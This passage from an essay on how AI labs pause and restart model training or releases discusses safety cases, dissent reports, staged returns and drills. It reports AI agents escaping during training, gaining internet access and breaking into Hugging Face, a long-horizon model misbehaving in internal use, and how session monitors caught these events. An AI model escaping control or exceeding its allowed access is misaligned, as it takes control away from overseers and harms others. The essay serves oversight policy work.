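OpenAI tested a repair in a similar way in July 2026. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw new kinds of failure during limited internal use. It then built new tests and a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The test is sensible, but OpenAI graded it itself, and replaying old failures gives little evidence of whether the safeguards would catch new ones.

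The second condition is that somebody other than the repair team reviews the evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants.

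*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, gives the most detailed account of these guidelines. Someone from another team checks the safety case for flaws, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem later undermines the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run immediately. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

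The dissent report is the part of this procedure that helps ordinary employees most. Somebody has to argue against every run, so the argument doesn't depend on a worried person finding the courage to object. But the writer of the report has no veto. If three leaders could each veto a run, and each independently vetoed 20% of sound runs, as in the earlier committee example, they would block about half of all sound runs. In practice the leaders probably share the same reasons to go ahead, so the greater risk may be that none of them ever vetoes a run.

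The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. By November, however, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves open who must review them. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, published in thezvi, doubted that the guidelines would be enough, but said they would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented them.

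A company could set the bar for restarting too high. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. That may be right for a new generation of models, but if the Bengali filter had to wait for a complete safety case, a two-week hold could last for years. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case concerns deployment "in a given context". The evaluator showed that the company's argument didn't cover Bengali, so the company should have to repair only that part.

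The third condition is a staged return. The company might give the repaired model to 1% of customers for two days, watch the Bengali requests, and then open it to everyone. OpenAI did something comparable in August, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A company can also give its models less freedom after a restart. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI had cut the models off from the internet when it resumed training on October 1 after its September pause.

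Each stage of the return needs a condition for going back, such as a single dangerous answer in Bengali, because without one the stages only slow the release.

### Testing the procedure

A company can't know whether its procedure works until somebody has used it, and it is better to find the faults in a drill than during a real hold. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework included "safety drills", which *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* describes as a good way to test how the company's culture would hold up in an emergency.

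OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring in place. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, this was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI built the monitoring after studying this incident, so it should catch a replay of it. The real incident in September is better evidence. The system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

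Drills for people test whether a message reaches someone who will act on it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs exercises in which staff try to deliver a simulated warning in under ten minutes.

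A laboratory could ask an outside observer to file an unannounced test objection twice a year, on a Friday evening when few people are at work. The observer would time how long the laboratory took to put the release on hold, try to release the model anyway, and check whether the committee's deputies knew they were deputies. The laboratory should also practise the restart, using a copy of any service that customers depend on. Drills cannot show whether an executive would accept a $50 million delay.

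Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for a company that claims its staff can stop a model. The company must name the person who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, and provide a number that an outsider can check. It must also describe a stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened. For the number, they prefer their count of changed decisions to a count of stops, because frequent stops can mean either that supervisors are alert or that the earlier work was poor.

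Control Room would pass only part of this test. OpenAI has given one number, the 35-second cutoff, but CIOL found no independent test results and no figures on how often the company had used the system or how many false alarms had stopped a job. The reports don't name anyone who is accountable for the decision to stop. OpenAI could fix much of this in a paragraph, even if it had to say that no employee had ever used the system to stop a colleague's work. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that they would prefer "we have not yet stopped anything" to a description of a process.
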